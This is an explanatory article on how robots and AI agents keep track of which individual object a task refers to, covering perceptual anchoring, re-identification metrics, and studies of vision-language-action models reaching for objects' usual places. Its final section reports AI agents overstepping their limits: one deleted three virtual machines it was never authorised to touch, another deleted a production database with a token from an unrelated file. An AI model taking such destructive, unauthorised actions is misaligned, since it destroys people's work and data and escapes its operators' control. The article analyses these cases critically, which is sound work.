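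Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman called such a record an object file. The mind keeps it temporarily for one object and updates it as the object moves or changes, much like a robot's anchor. In a 1992 experiment with Brian Gibbs, they briefly showed letters inside two shapes, removed the letters and moved the shapes. When a letter reappeared, people named it slightly faster if it was in the same shape as before. The shapes looked the same, so viewers must have linked each letter to its shape's path. Later experiments found that people also use colour and other features to decide whether an object is the same one.

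Infants seem to rely on paths before they rely on appearance. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed babies a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a ball that did the same on the other side. When the screen came down, there was sometimes only one object. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at this, as if they had expected two. Ten-month-olds did not, unless they had first seen both toys at the same time, which showed that there were two. Looking time is an indirect measure, and Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) found that younger infants could use appearance in simpler scenes. The ten-month-olds may therefore have noticed the difference between the toys but been unable to use it in such a long sequence of events.

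## Recognising the object again after losing sight of it

A robot that tracks a cup without interruption can tell it from an identical one by its path. The robot loses track of that path when it leaves the room or someone shuts the cup in a cupboard. When the robot next sees a cup, it has to use the cup's appearance and position, along with its own records, to decide whether this is the same cup.

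### Keeping a record of an object that is out of sight

In robotics, the record for this purpose is the anchor. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined anchoring as the task of linking a symbol to the percepts of one particular object and keeping that link up to date. A percept is a set of measurements that seem to come from one object, such as a patch of the camera image with its colour and size. At time *t*, the anchor for the symbol *x* can be written as

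$$\alpha_t^x = (x,\; \pi_t,\; \phi_t)$$

where *x* is a symbol such as "mug-1", π<sub>t</sub> is the latest percept, and φ<sub>t</sub> is the robot's best estimate of the mug's attributes. Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring*, separate attributes that stay the same, such as colour, from those that change, such as position. The robot has to store each changing attribute with a time.

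Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe what a robot does with anchors:

- **Acquire** creates an anchor when a percept matches no existing one.
- **Find** takes a symbol and a description, such as "Silvia's cup", and looks for an anchor or percept that fits. The match is partial if the robot has yet to observe some of the described properties.
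- **Track** updates an anchor with new percepts. After a gap, many systems call this step **reacquire**.
- **Deletion** removes anchors that no longer seem to correspond to anything.

Their example is a robot that patrols a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose. Two green rubbish bins looked alike, but the robot had detected ethanol at one of them and stored the smell in that bin's anchor. The anchor kept the smell while the camera supplied new percepts. When someone removed a bin, its anchor lost a little "life" each time the robot should have seen the bin but did not, and eventually the robot deleted the anchor.

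Deleting an anchor is risky when the goal was specified by pointing. If the bin reappears a day after its anchor was deleted, the robot gives it a new anchor, and a task tied to the old one no longer refers to any object. Coradeschi and Loutfi suggest moving old anchors to a long-term memory. An agent with an unfinished task should at least keep the anchor for the task's object and mark the object as missing.

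To choose between acquiring and reacquiring, the robot needs a rule for when a percept matches an anchor. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) compares the percept with the anchor on object class, colour, size, position and the time since the last sighting. Each comparison gives a score between 0 and 1. The position score is *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* is the distance from the last known place. If *d* is in metres, a cup that has not moved scores 1 and a cup 20 cm away scores 0.82, so position alone barely distinguishes the two cups on the table.

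Earlier systems mostly used hand-written rules to combine such comparisons. Persson and colleagues instead had people judge whether objects in changing scenes were new or already known. This gave them 5,400 labelled comparisons from which a classifier could learn the rule. Some scenes contained an identical but physically different object.

### Objects inside other objects

An object can also move while it is out of sight, usually because something is carrying it. In *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring*, Liang, Choi and Kwok (2021) have the robot assume that an unseen object is still where it was last seen, unless an action has attached it to something else. If the robot inserts a plug into a case, it records the plug as attached to the case and updates the plug's estimated position whenever the case moves. Attachments can form chains, so if a gripper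 is holding the case, the plug's estimated position moves with the gripper.

Liang and colleagues tested the rules on 1,371 ten-second animated videos in which a small golden ball moves among larger shapes. A cone can cover the ball and slide away with it. They compared their system with OPNet, a neural network trained on such videos, and with a simple program that follows the object nearest to where the ball vanished. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions in a 360-by-240-pixel picture.

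| The ball is… | Liang and colleagues | OPNet | Nearest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Behind something | 2.4 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Under a cone | 2.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Moving under a cone | 4.7 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The comparison favours the rules somewhat, because Liang and colleagues' system used the dataset's own labels for the moments when a cone covered something. A robot has that information about its own actions, but it would have to recognise people's actions from video. The system failed mainly when the ball moved while behind another object, because one of its rules was that unseen objects stay put.

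Sometimes the robot can't tell which of two boxes a mug is behind. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues extended anchors to hold several possible positions, each with a probability. A single average position would put the mug between the boxes, even though it is behind one of them.

### Recognising an individual from images

Computer vision researchers have mostly studied re-identification with people who walk from one security camera's view into another's. The usual method is to train a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same individual get similar lists. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, describes a common training rule, the triplet loss. It uses an image *a*, another image *p* of the same individual, and an image *n* of a different one:

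$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose two photos of the blue cup are 0.4 apart, a photo of another cup is 0.5 from the first, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.2, so training pulls the blue cup's photos together and pushes the other cup's photo away until the difference between the two distances reaches 0.3. The trained network can then compare individuals it has never seen.

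At test time, the system receives a new image, the query, and sorts a gallery of stored images from most to least similar to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top image shows the right individual. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on how high the other correct images rank. If the gallery holds three photos of the cup and they come 1st, 3rd and 6th, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision for the query is 0.72. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all queries.

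The best system in the survey *Evolution of ReID* (2025) has a rank-1 accuracy of 97.6% and an mAP of 95.0% on Market-1501, a standard set of images of 1,501 people from six cameras on a university campus.

### When the right individual may be absent

The scores on Market-1501 are closed-set scores, meaning every query has a correct match in the gallery. The system only has to rank the images and never has to report that none of them match. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), most academic work on face identification makes this assumption, although in police use the person may not be in the gallery. False arrests have followed when the top-ranked person was the wrong one.

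In an open-set test, some queries have no match, so the system must reject even the most similar image if its similarity falls below a threshold. *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores* (2025) adds that the system should then create a new identity for the newcomer, which is the same step as acquiring an anchor. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) gives the two error rates that the US standards institute NIST uses for faces. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone who is not in the gallery that still return a person, and the miss rate is the share of searches for someone in the gallery that fail to return them.

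A method that does well on closed-set scores can do badly on open-set ones. In *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining several recognisers on LTCC, a set of images of people who change their clothes. They set each threshold so that 1% of searches for absent people gave a false positive.

| Way of combining recognisers | Rank-1 accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) |
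|---|---|---|
| QME, a trained method | 80.7 | 60.7 |
| Highest score from any recogniser | 76.1 | 32.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, with QME | 80.5 | 29.1 |

QME has the best rank-1 accuracy, but it misses twice as many people as the other two. The miss rates are imprecise, and the lowest had a standard deviation of 21 points across ten trials.

Part of Yao and colleagues' improvement comes from adjusting the match scores for each person. Some people resemble many others, so strangers' images score high against theirs. The method measures how high the most similar strangers score and corrects for it. On CCVID, a set of videos, this step alone reduced the miss rate from 19.1% to 11.0%. A robot could similarly require a closer match for a plain white cup than for a hand-painted one.

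### Thirty similar cups

Even an accurate recogniser makes many false matches when there are many lookalikes. Suppose a building contains 30 similar cups, including the right one. The recogniser accepts the right cup 95% of the time and each wrong cup 1% of the time. If the robot checks them all, it can expect 0.95 correct matches and 29 × 0.01 = 0.29 false ones. The share of reported matches that are right is

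$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.29} \approx 0.77$$

If there is an even chance that the cup has left the building, the robot can expect only half as many correct matches and just as many false ones:

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475 + 0.29} \approx 0.62$$

If the cup has gone and the false-match rate is 1% per cup, the chance that at least one of the other 29 matches is 1 − 0.99<sup>29</sup>, or about 25%. To get this false positive rate per search down to 1%, as in Yao and colleagues' test, the robot would need a false-match rate of about 0.035% per cup.

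The calculation treats the errors as independent, but in practice one of the 29 may be an exact twin that matches every time, while the others almost never do. Another photo from the same spot doesn't help much, because the recogniser will probably repeat its mistake. A further test with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the 77% to more than 99%, so a different type of evidence is worth looking for.

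### Changes in clothing, light and viewpoint

Recognition also gets worse when conditions differ from those in training. Balasubramanian tested 11 models on nine sets of images of people. One model, CLIP-ReID, was trained on images from 15 indoor and outdoor cameras at a university. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 66% on new images from that set and 58% on images from another university's cameras. It fell to 39% in a dim underground station and 14% on a set with partly hidden people, large lighting changes and unusual viewpoints. On photographs of celebrities, it was 8%. A developer can't assume that a published score will hold in a new kitchen, and should measure the error rates there.

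When people change their clothes, the system has to use features that stay the same, such as the face, body shape and way of walking. Which feature is most reliable depends on the images. In Yao and colleagues' tests on two datasets, the face recogniser AdaFace had a rank-1 accuracy of 94% on CCVID but 18.5% on LTCC, probably because few LTCC images show a face clearly. They also found that the most reliable feature varies from person to person, so their method gives each recogniser a different weight for each person, based on how well it distinguishes that person's stored images from everyone else's.

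An object may look different when the robot sees it again, just as a person may after changing clothes. A cup may be full, dirty or turned so that its handle is hidden, and a car may have a new coat of paint. The robot should give more weight to features that stay the same through such changes, so it needs to know which changes are likely.

### Where and when the robot last saw it

The place and time of a sighting can provide evidence that doesn't depend on appearance. Let *v* be the visual evidence and *x* the place and time. If they are independent once it is known whether the two sightings are of the same individual, Bayes' rule gives

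$$\log \frac{P(\text{same} \mid v, x)}{P(\text{different} \mid v, x)} = \log \frac{P(v \mid \text{same})}{P(v \mid \text{different})} + \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{same})}{P(x \mid \text{different})} + \log \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

A cup's location is evidence that it is the right cup only if the right cup is more likely to be there than the others are. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the missing cup is in the kitchen. If 60% of the other cups are there too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding a cup in the kitchen doesn't help identify it. But suppose the robot finds a cup on the windowsill where it last saw the right one. If the right cup would still be there 80% of the time and a given lookalike only 2% of the time, the location multiplies the odds that this is the right cup rather than that lookalike by 40.

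Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, measured how much evidence about time and place helps on the Market-1501 benchmark. They started from an existing program that scored time gaps by how common they were among true matches, without dividing by how common they were among all pairs. The program gained 2.30 points of mAP, but this was almost entirely an artefact of how the benchmark is scored. Market-1501 never counts an image from the query's own camera as a correct match, so a rule that only moved those images down the ranking gained 2.19 points without modelling people's movements.

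The correct ratio, used with the same rule, raised the score by 5.62 points from 86.2%. About 3.43 of those points disappeared when Fauzan and colleagues shuffled the times in the training data, so that part of the gain came from real movements. The evidence corrected the top-ranked match for 4.2% of queries and made it wrong for 0.1%. It helped a weaker recogniser about twice as much. Most of the benefit came when the true matches were in the same video sequence as the query, so a robot should rely on location less as the gap gets longer.

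### Finding a user's own cup

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling a robot arm has never seen the user's cup, so it treats "my cup" as "a cup". *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* describes a way to work around this without changing the VLA.

The user supplies about five photos of the cup. At the start of a task, the system matches each photo to the detected cup with the most similar embedding, then selects the cup matched by the most photos. It tints that cup in the camera image, for example red, and changes the instruction from "pick up my cup" to "pick up the red cup". SAM 2 then keeps the tint on the same cup from frame to frame.

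The VLA needs both the tint and the new wording. In simulated tasks with one type of arm, it succeeded 83.5% of the time with both, 18.8% with only the new wording, and 5.2% with only the tint. Using one reference photo instead of five lowered success to 61.9%, while using seven raised it only to 85.2%.

The researchers also used a real arm with eight everyday objects, each beside two lookalikes of the same type.

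| Method | Pointing out the object (%) | Picking it up and placing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| VLA with a written description or a learned word for the object | 40.0–45.0 | 27.5–31.2 |
| VLA with reference photos and tint | 80.0 | 58.8 |

Guessing among three objects would be right a third of the time, so the VLA alone was no better than chance at pointing out the right one. Written descriptions helped a little, and showing the VLA which object to use helped most.

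In simulation, the tracker found the object again in 94% of episodes when the researchers hid it for 2.4 seconds, and in 64% when they hid it for 4.8 seconds. The system runs the comparison with the photos only at the start of a task, so it doesn't use them to correct the tracker later.

These are closed-set results, since the user's object was always on the table. The system tints whichever cup gets the most votes, however poor the match, and skips the tint only if it finds no cup. If the user's cup were in the dishwasher, the system would tint a lookalike. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent some of these errors, but the developer would have to set the threshold using scenes without the right cup. The photos also work only if the cup has some distinctive visible feature. The test cup was yellow with an animal's face on it, but five photos of a plain white cup would match an identical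 cup equally well.

### Evidence for an individual and evidence for a kind

A feature helps to identify an individual only if the lookalikes rarely share it. If all 30 cups carry the same logo, reading the logo perfectly doesn't change the odds that a given cup is the right one. If instead the right cup has a chip in its rim that the camera would see 90% of the time, and only one in 200 similar cups appears to have such a chip, then seeing the chip multiplies those odds by 180. The table sorts common types of evidence by what they identify.

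| Evidence | What it identifies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape, logo, model number, product barcode | A kind | Every object of the design has it |
| Scratches, chips, stains | An individual, if the pattern is rare | The mark faces away, or someone has repaired or cleaned the object |
| Serial number | An individual | The camera misreads it, or it belongs to a part that someone has replaced |
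| Radio tag or printed code stuck to the object | The tag | Someone moves the tag to another object |
| History of location | An individual, if there are no gaps | Another object takes its place during a gap |
| File path | A role | A program writes a new file to the same path |
| Checksum of a file's contents | A kind | Every exact copy has the same checksum |
| File or volume ID | An individual within one system | Some systems reuse an ID after deletion |

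Two photos may have similar embeddings because the cups in them share a design or because they share marks such as scratches, and a network trained to tell cup designs apart may ignore scratches altogether. A developer can check this by photographing two cups of the same design many times and testing whether the embeddings are more similar for photos of the same cup than for photos of different cups.

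A new scratch is weak evidence that this is a different cup, because the original could have been scratched since the robot last saw it. If the original had a chip in its rim and this cup doesn't, that is much stronger evidence, as long as the robot has looked at the whole rim, because a chipped rim doesn't repair itself.

The robot can collect most of this evidence only while it still knows which cup is which. When the person points, it should photograph the cup from several sides, including the base, and record its position and any serial number or unusual marks. If the two cups look identical, someone can put a sticker on the right one before the robot looks away. Persson and colleagues note that an earlier tracking system relied on printed tags to tell its boxes apart, which they considered too restrictive for general use, but labelling one cup that matters to its owner takes little effort.

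## Making the robot's movements follow the named object

A robot that has found the right cup still has to move its hand to it. The design of a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not guarantee that the robot's movements depend on where the named object is. The arm may instead go to where the object stood during training.

*LIBERO-PRO*, the October 2025 benchmark in which an arm grasped where a missing bottle usually stood, modifies LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by barely visible amounts, and leading models score above 90%. When *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, the model picked up the soup. As *LIBERO-PRO* moved objects further from their usual places, success fell to zero, sooner for OpenVLA and π0 than for the newer π0.5.

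In a single example from the same benchmark, a meaningless instruction barely changed the arm's movements, which suggests that VLAs ignore language. However, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that the effect of the instruction depends on the task. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for LIBERO's Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% for its Goal tasks. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them, whereas in the Object tasks the model can often infer the task from the layout. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, had to correct how the modified benchmark delivers instructions to the models, so some of its original scores may be inaccurate.

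### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

Suppose a robot learnt to fetch the blue cup from the left side of the table, but the cup has since swapped places with a green one. When someone asks for the blue cup, the arm still goes left. The look of the table may trigger the usual movement, whatever the person asks for. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a scene shortcut. The words "blue cup" may instead trigger a movement to the left, whatever is there now, which the paper calls an instruction shortcut.

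Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on LIBERO's Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They began by swapping the requested object with another one. With five of the models, the gripper closed where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the object itself. With π0.5, it closed at the demonstrated location in 121 of 200 attempts and on the object in 42.

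Both shortcuts lead to the same place in this test. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues left each scene as it was in training but asked for a different object. They chose five combinations in which the requested object, its own training place, and the target of the scene's original task were all in different locations. The table shows where the gripper first closed, leaving out a few attempts that ended elsewhere.

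| Model | Attempts | Original task's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut. The three π models responded to the new request, but they went to where the newly requested object usually stood. A developer who checked only whether the arm's path changed with the instruction would wrongly conclude that the π models were finding the object.

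### A model that locates the object but reaches elsewhere

These models process information as small units called tokens, which represent patches of the camera images, words in the instruction, or movements the model is about to produce. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. If the tokens for "wine bottle" take much of their information from the patches that show the bottle, the model has probably located it.

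In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object when it was moved, but the arm still usually went to the old position. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, the image patches showing the object received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch. In the four other models they measured, this ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5.

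To test whether the arm used this information at all, Zhang and colleagues blocked two pathways from the instruction to the movements by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer. In the image-mediated pathway, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the movement tokens. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to the movement tokens. The table gives the results for π0.5 over 200 attempts with swapped objects.

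| Pathway blocked | Correct reaches | Closed at the training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image-mediated | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues excluded two of the five tasks from the count of correct reaches. In those tasks, the moved object stood where other objects had stood in training, so a shortcut could have led the arm there. This exclusion is why the first row has 29 correct reaches instead of about 42, and why the number of completed tasks can exceed the number of correct reaches.

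Blocking the image-mediated pathway eliminated the correct reaches, so those reaches depended on the image. Blocking the direct pathway instead more than doubled the number of correct reaches. The same instruction was directing the arm towards the object through the image-mediated pathway and towards the object's old location through the direct pathway.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct pathway carries, using a task that asked for orange juice. They gave the movement tokens the instruction for a different object and gave the image tokens no instruction. The gripper closed at that object's location in training in all 50 attempts, compared with 30 when neither set of tokens received an instruction.

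None of this is visible while the objects are in their usual places. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the requested object in 249 of 250 attempts with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 with the image-mediated pathway blocked. In these scenes either pathway is nearly enough on its own, so a high score doesn't show which one the arm relies on.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

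Zhang and colleagues turned this experiment into a remedy called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no further training. π0.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in ten steps. At each step, the network calculates a direction *v* in which to adjust the numbers. The remedy calculates *v* three times per step: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens blocked from the object names, and once with the direct pathway blocked. Subtraction then gives the contribution of each pathway:

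$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image-mediated blocked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct blocked}}$$

The model then uses an adjusted direction:

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

Zhang and colleagues set *a* to 5, which amplifies the image-mediated contribution, and *b* to 1, which removes the direct one.

Suppose *v* is a movement along a line, with the cup to the right (positive) and its old place to the left (negative). The model would normally move the arm 2 cm to the left, but would move it 2.5 cm left without the image-mediated pathway and 0.5 cm left without the direct one. Then *v<sub>g</sub>* is 0.5 and *v<sub>d</sub>* is −1.5, so the adjusted movement is −2 + 5 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, or 2 cm to the right. If only the direct contribution were removed, the arm would still move 0.5 cm to the left.

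An older approach compares the model's output with and without the whole instruction and amplifies the difference. In this example the two contributions add up to 1 cm to the left, so amplifying them together pushes the arm further from the cup. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a method called CAG. It reduced correct reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts ended on the butter, which was in the soup's old place.

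On the ten Object tasks with swapped objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen *a* and *b* partly using tasks that also appear in these results. The gains were smaller on attempts that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those used to choose the values, where reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%.

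The method can only amplify information the model already has. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed no preference for the correct bottle, and guidance never produced a correct reach when that bottle was swapped. Correct reaches were also less common when objects were farther from their training places. In a test that moved ten objects, guidance raised correct reaches from 16 to 67 out of 143 at distances of 20 to 30 cm, but beyond 30 cm the arm reached correctly in only 17 of 246 trials.

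### How far other studies agree

Chen and colleagues also found that instructions tend to trigger familiar movements. They ran 381 tests of π0.5 in which they changed the request or the positions of objects, and compared what the arm did with its training tasks. In 69% of the tests, it performed a familiar task or a mixture of two, usually the task from the original scene. In 27%, it did what the changed situation required or came close. The movements were rarely clumsy. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, the robot neatly put a bowl there, as it had in training.

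When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so it was not blindly replaying recorded positions either. In nine tests they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for whichever object now stood in roughly the usual place. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. π0.5's movement tokens attend less to the object when the gripper is further from it, so vision may correct the last few centimetres of a movement without changing its destination.

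Studies disagree more about which shortcut π0.5 takes. Jiang and colleagues also asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, and π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of attempts and the requested one in 13.0%. They interpret this as evidence that the scene determines the behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' similar test, only 36 of 200 attempts ended at the original target's place. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. LIBERO's Object tasks share only two training places, so in many of Jiang and colleagues' combinations the requested object's training place was probably where the original target stood. Both shortcuts would then lead to the original target. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of π0.5.

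In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching to measure how much each part of an instruction affects the movement. They ran a model on a normal instruction and an altered one, copied an internal signal from one run into the other, and measured how the predicted movement changed. They did this for π0.5 and for GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, at 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations. Reversing a word such as "left" or deleting the instruction had a large effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about as small as that of replacing a noun with a synonym.

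That fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that an unrelated noun changes the predicted movement less than the name of another visible object does, and much less than a random sentence does. Wulff and Cangelosi's results for π0.5 are less certain because they mostly used a fast approximation of patching, which correlated closely with exact patching for GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never ran a complete task, so their results show which words influence the movement, but not whether the influence is in the right direction.

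### What the internal measurements can show

Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the requested object from the model's internal signals for the instruction. The probe was almost always right, even though the arm usually reached for another object. This rules out the model losing the object's name as it processes the instruction. The result is weak evidence of anything more, because a model can retain a name given in the instruction without finding the object in the image.

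Attention maps provide a link to the image, but they don't show whether the arm uses it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention stayed on the tomato sauce. They say this doesn't establish a cause. The example may also be unusually bad, because π0.5 recognised the barbecue sauce only weakly in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

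Interventions are stronger evidence. Besides the blocking experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to produce movements with one from another task, leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, but in none of the 200 attempts without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also cut it off from the live camera images.

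Blocking a pathway does not fully separate the kinds of information either. The instruction's tokens have already taken in some of the image before the movement tokens use them, so the direct pathway carries some visual information. The image tokens may also carry information about usual places. Blocking only the object's name in the direct pathway changed almost nothing (30 correct reaches instead of 29), perhaps because the other words had already absorbed what the name conveyed.

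All the blocking experiments took place in simulation with one type of arm, but the behaviour also occurs on real robots. In six real scenes, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. None of these studies tested whether the same two pathways compete on a real robot, where lighting and camera noise could weaken the image-mediated pathway. They also don't report results for π0.7, a newer model from the developer of π0.5.

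### When the named object is not on the table

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, used a simpler test on a real robot arm. They put one object on the table, such as ketchup, and asked for either that object or another, such as mustard. They tried every combination of four products 20 times. A robot that followed the words would pick up the object only when it matched the request. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the wrong product, often more than 75% of the time.

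Vo and colleagues argue that training for action erodes grounding. The vision-language model (VLM) inside a VLA can connect names to objects at first, but robot training rewards only correct movements. Each of the 2,000 demonstrations they recorded had a single object beside a bin, and the instruction always named that object, so a model could copy all of them by picking up whatever was there, without using its name.

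The grid of results doesn't prove that grounding was lost in training, because Vo and colleagues did not run the same test on the models before training. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same VLM, in which attention from an object's name followed the object when it was moved. After general robot training, and before any training on LIBERO, this pattern had disappeared from π0 and π0-FAST but not from π0.5. Action training can therefore erode grounding, but does not always do so.

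According to Vo and colleagues, π0.5's training included image-and-text tasks as well as robot data, which may have helped. In a second test with absent objects, π0.5 correctly left the table alone in about 40 of 100 attempts, while the other VLAs did so in 10 to 15. Image-and-text training can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of GR00T also had it and still did poorly.

Vo and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the other objects from the images the VLA receives. A separate VLM identifies the named object and the bin in the camera images, then software blanks out everything else and converts what remains into a depth image. With seven distractors on the table, two VLAs that received these images succeeded about 80% of the time, while ordinary VLAs succeeded less than 10% of the time. When the named object was absent, the two VLAs correctly did nothing in about 95% of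 attempts.

This works partly because it makes a crowded table look like the single-object scenes from training. The arm can still go to whatever is visible, as long as the only visible object to pick up is the right one. If the VLM picks the wrong cup, the VLA never sees the right one and can't correct the mistake.

### Why the training data allow it

Alignment researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralization. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learnt a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal. The same year, Shah and colleagues pointed out that this can happen even when the training reward is correct, because several goals can earn the same reward in training.

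VLAs mostly learn by copying demonstrations, not by earning rewards, but the difficulty is the same. Let *z*(*o*, *s*) be the position of object *o* in scene *s*, and let *h*(*o*) be its usual position. Suppose the arm aims for a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\, z(o, s) + (1 - \lambda)\, h(o)$$

If every demonstration has the object in its usual position, *z* equals *h* and every value of λ fits the data perfectly, so the demonstrations can't show whether the goal is the object (λ = 1) or the place (λ = 0). Once someone moves the object 30 cm, the two goals lead to points 30 cm apart. Real models don't simply average two positions, but π0.5 has something like both goals, with one pathway steering the robot towards each, so there may be no single answer to which goal it learnt.

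Chen and colleagues make a similar point with conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the task *T* remains once a model has a certain cue. In most of LIBERO, the instruction ℓ alone nearly always identifies the task, and so does the scene *s*:

$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

A model can therefore do well with either cue, so training doesn't eliminate either shortcut. If the settings file is always in the same folder in the training examples, an office agent could learn a similar shortcut and edit the file in that folder even when the user has named one elsewhere.

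More examples of the same kind don't help. Chen and colleagues trained on 25% to 100% of LIBERO's demonstrations, with the same number of training steps, and success with swapped objects or changed requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks. The model needs demonstrations in which the object's location varies, so that the same words require different movements.

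## When the object is missing or several fit: asking, stopping or substituting

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a case from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the AI agent to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one namespace, which is one of several separate lists of names, and did not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected. The system card describes such behaviour as rare but more common than with the previous model, and attributes it partly to a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

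In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The volume held the live data and its backups. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only".

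We can separate the binding error from the overreach of authority by supposing that each agent had been right about the object. If the first agent had found machines 1, 2 and 3, it would have had permission to delete them. Instead, it applied that permission to three other machines. It probably did not mistake machine 5 for machine 1, since the names were different. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for a deletion, so the agent would have exceeded its authority even if the volume had belonged only to staging. It also made a binding error. The ID in its command picked out exactly one volume, but the agent was wrong about what that volume was for.

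The PocketOS case rests largely on Crane's account and the agent's explanation. Writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent used a token it had found to delete a production volume, and says that Railway later recovered the data. He can't confirm what the agent assumed about staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such a confession from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Futurism considers Crane's account less than wholly reliable because it relies on the agent's self-diagnosis. The deletion is therefore well established, but a binding error is only a plausible explanation for it.

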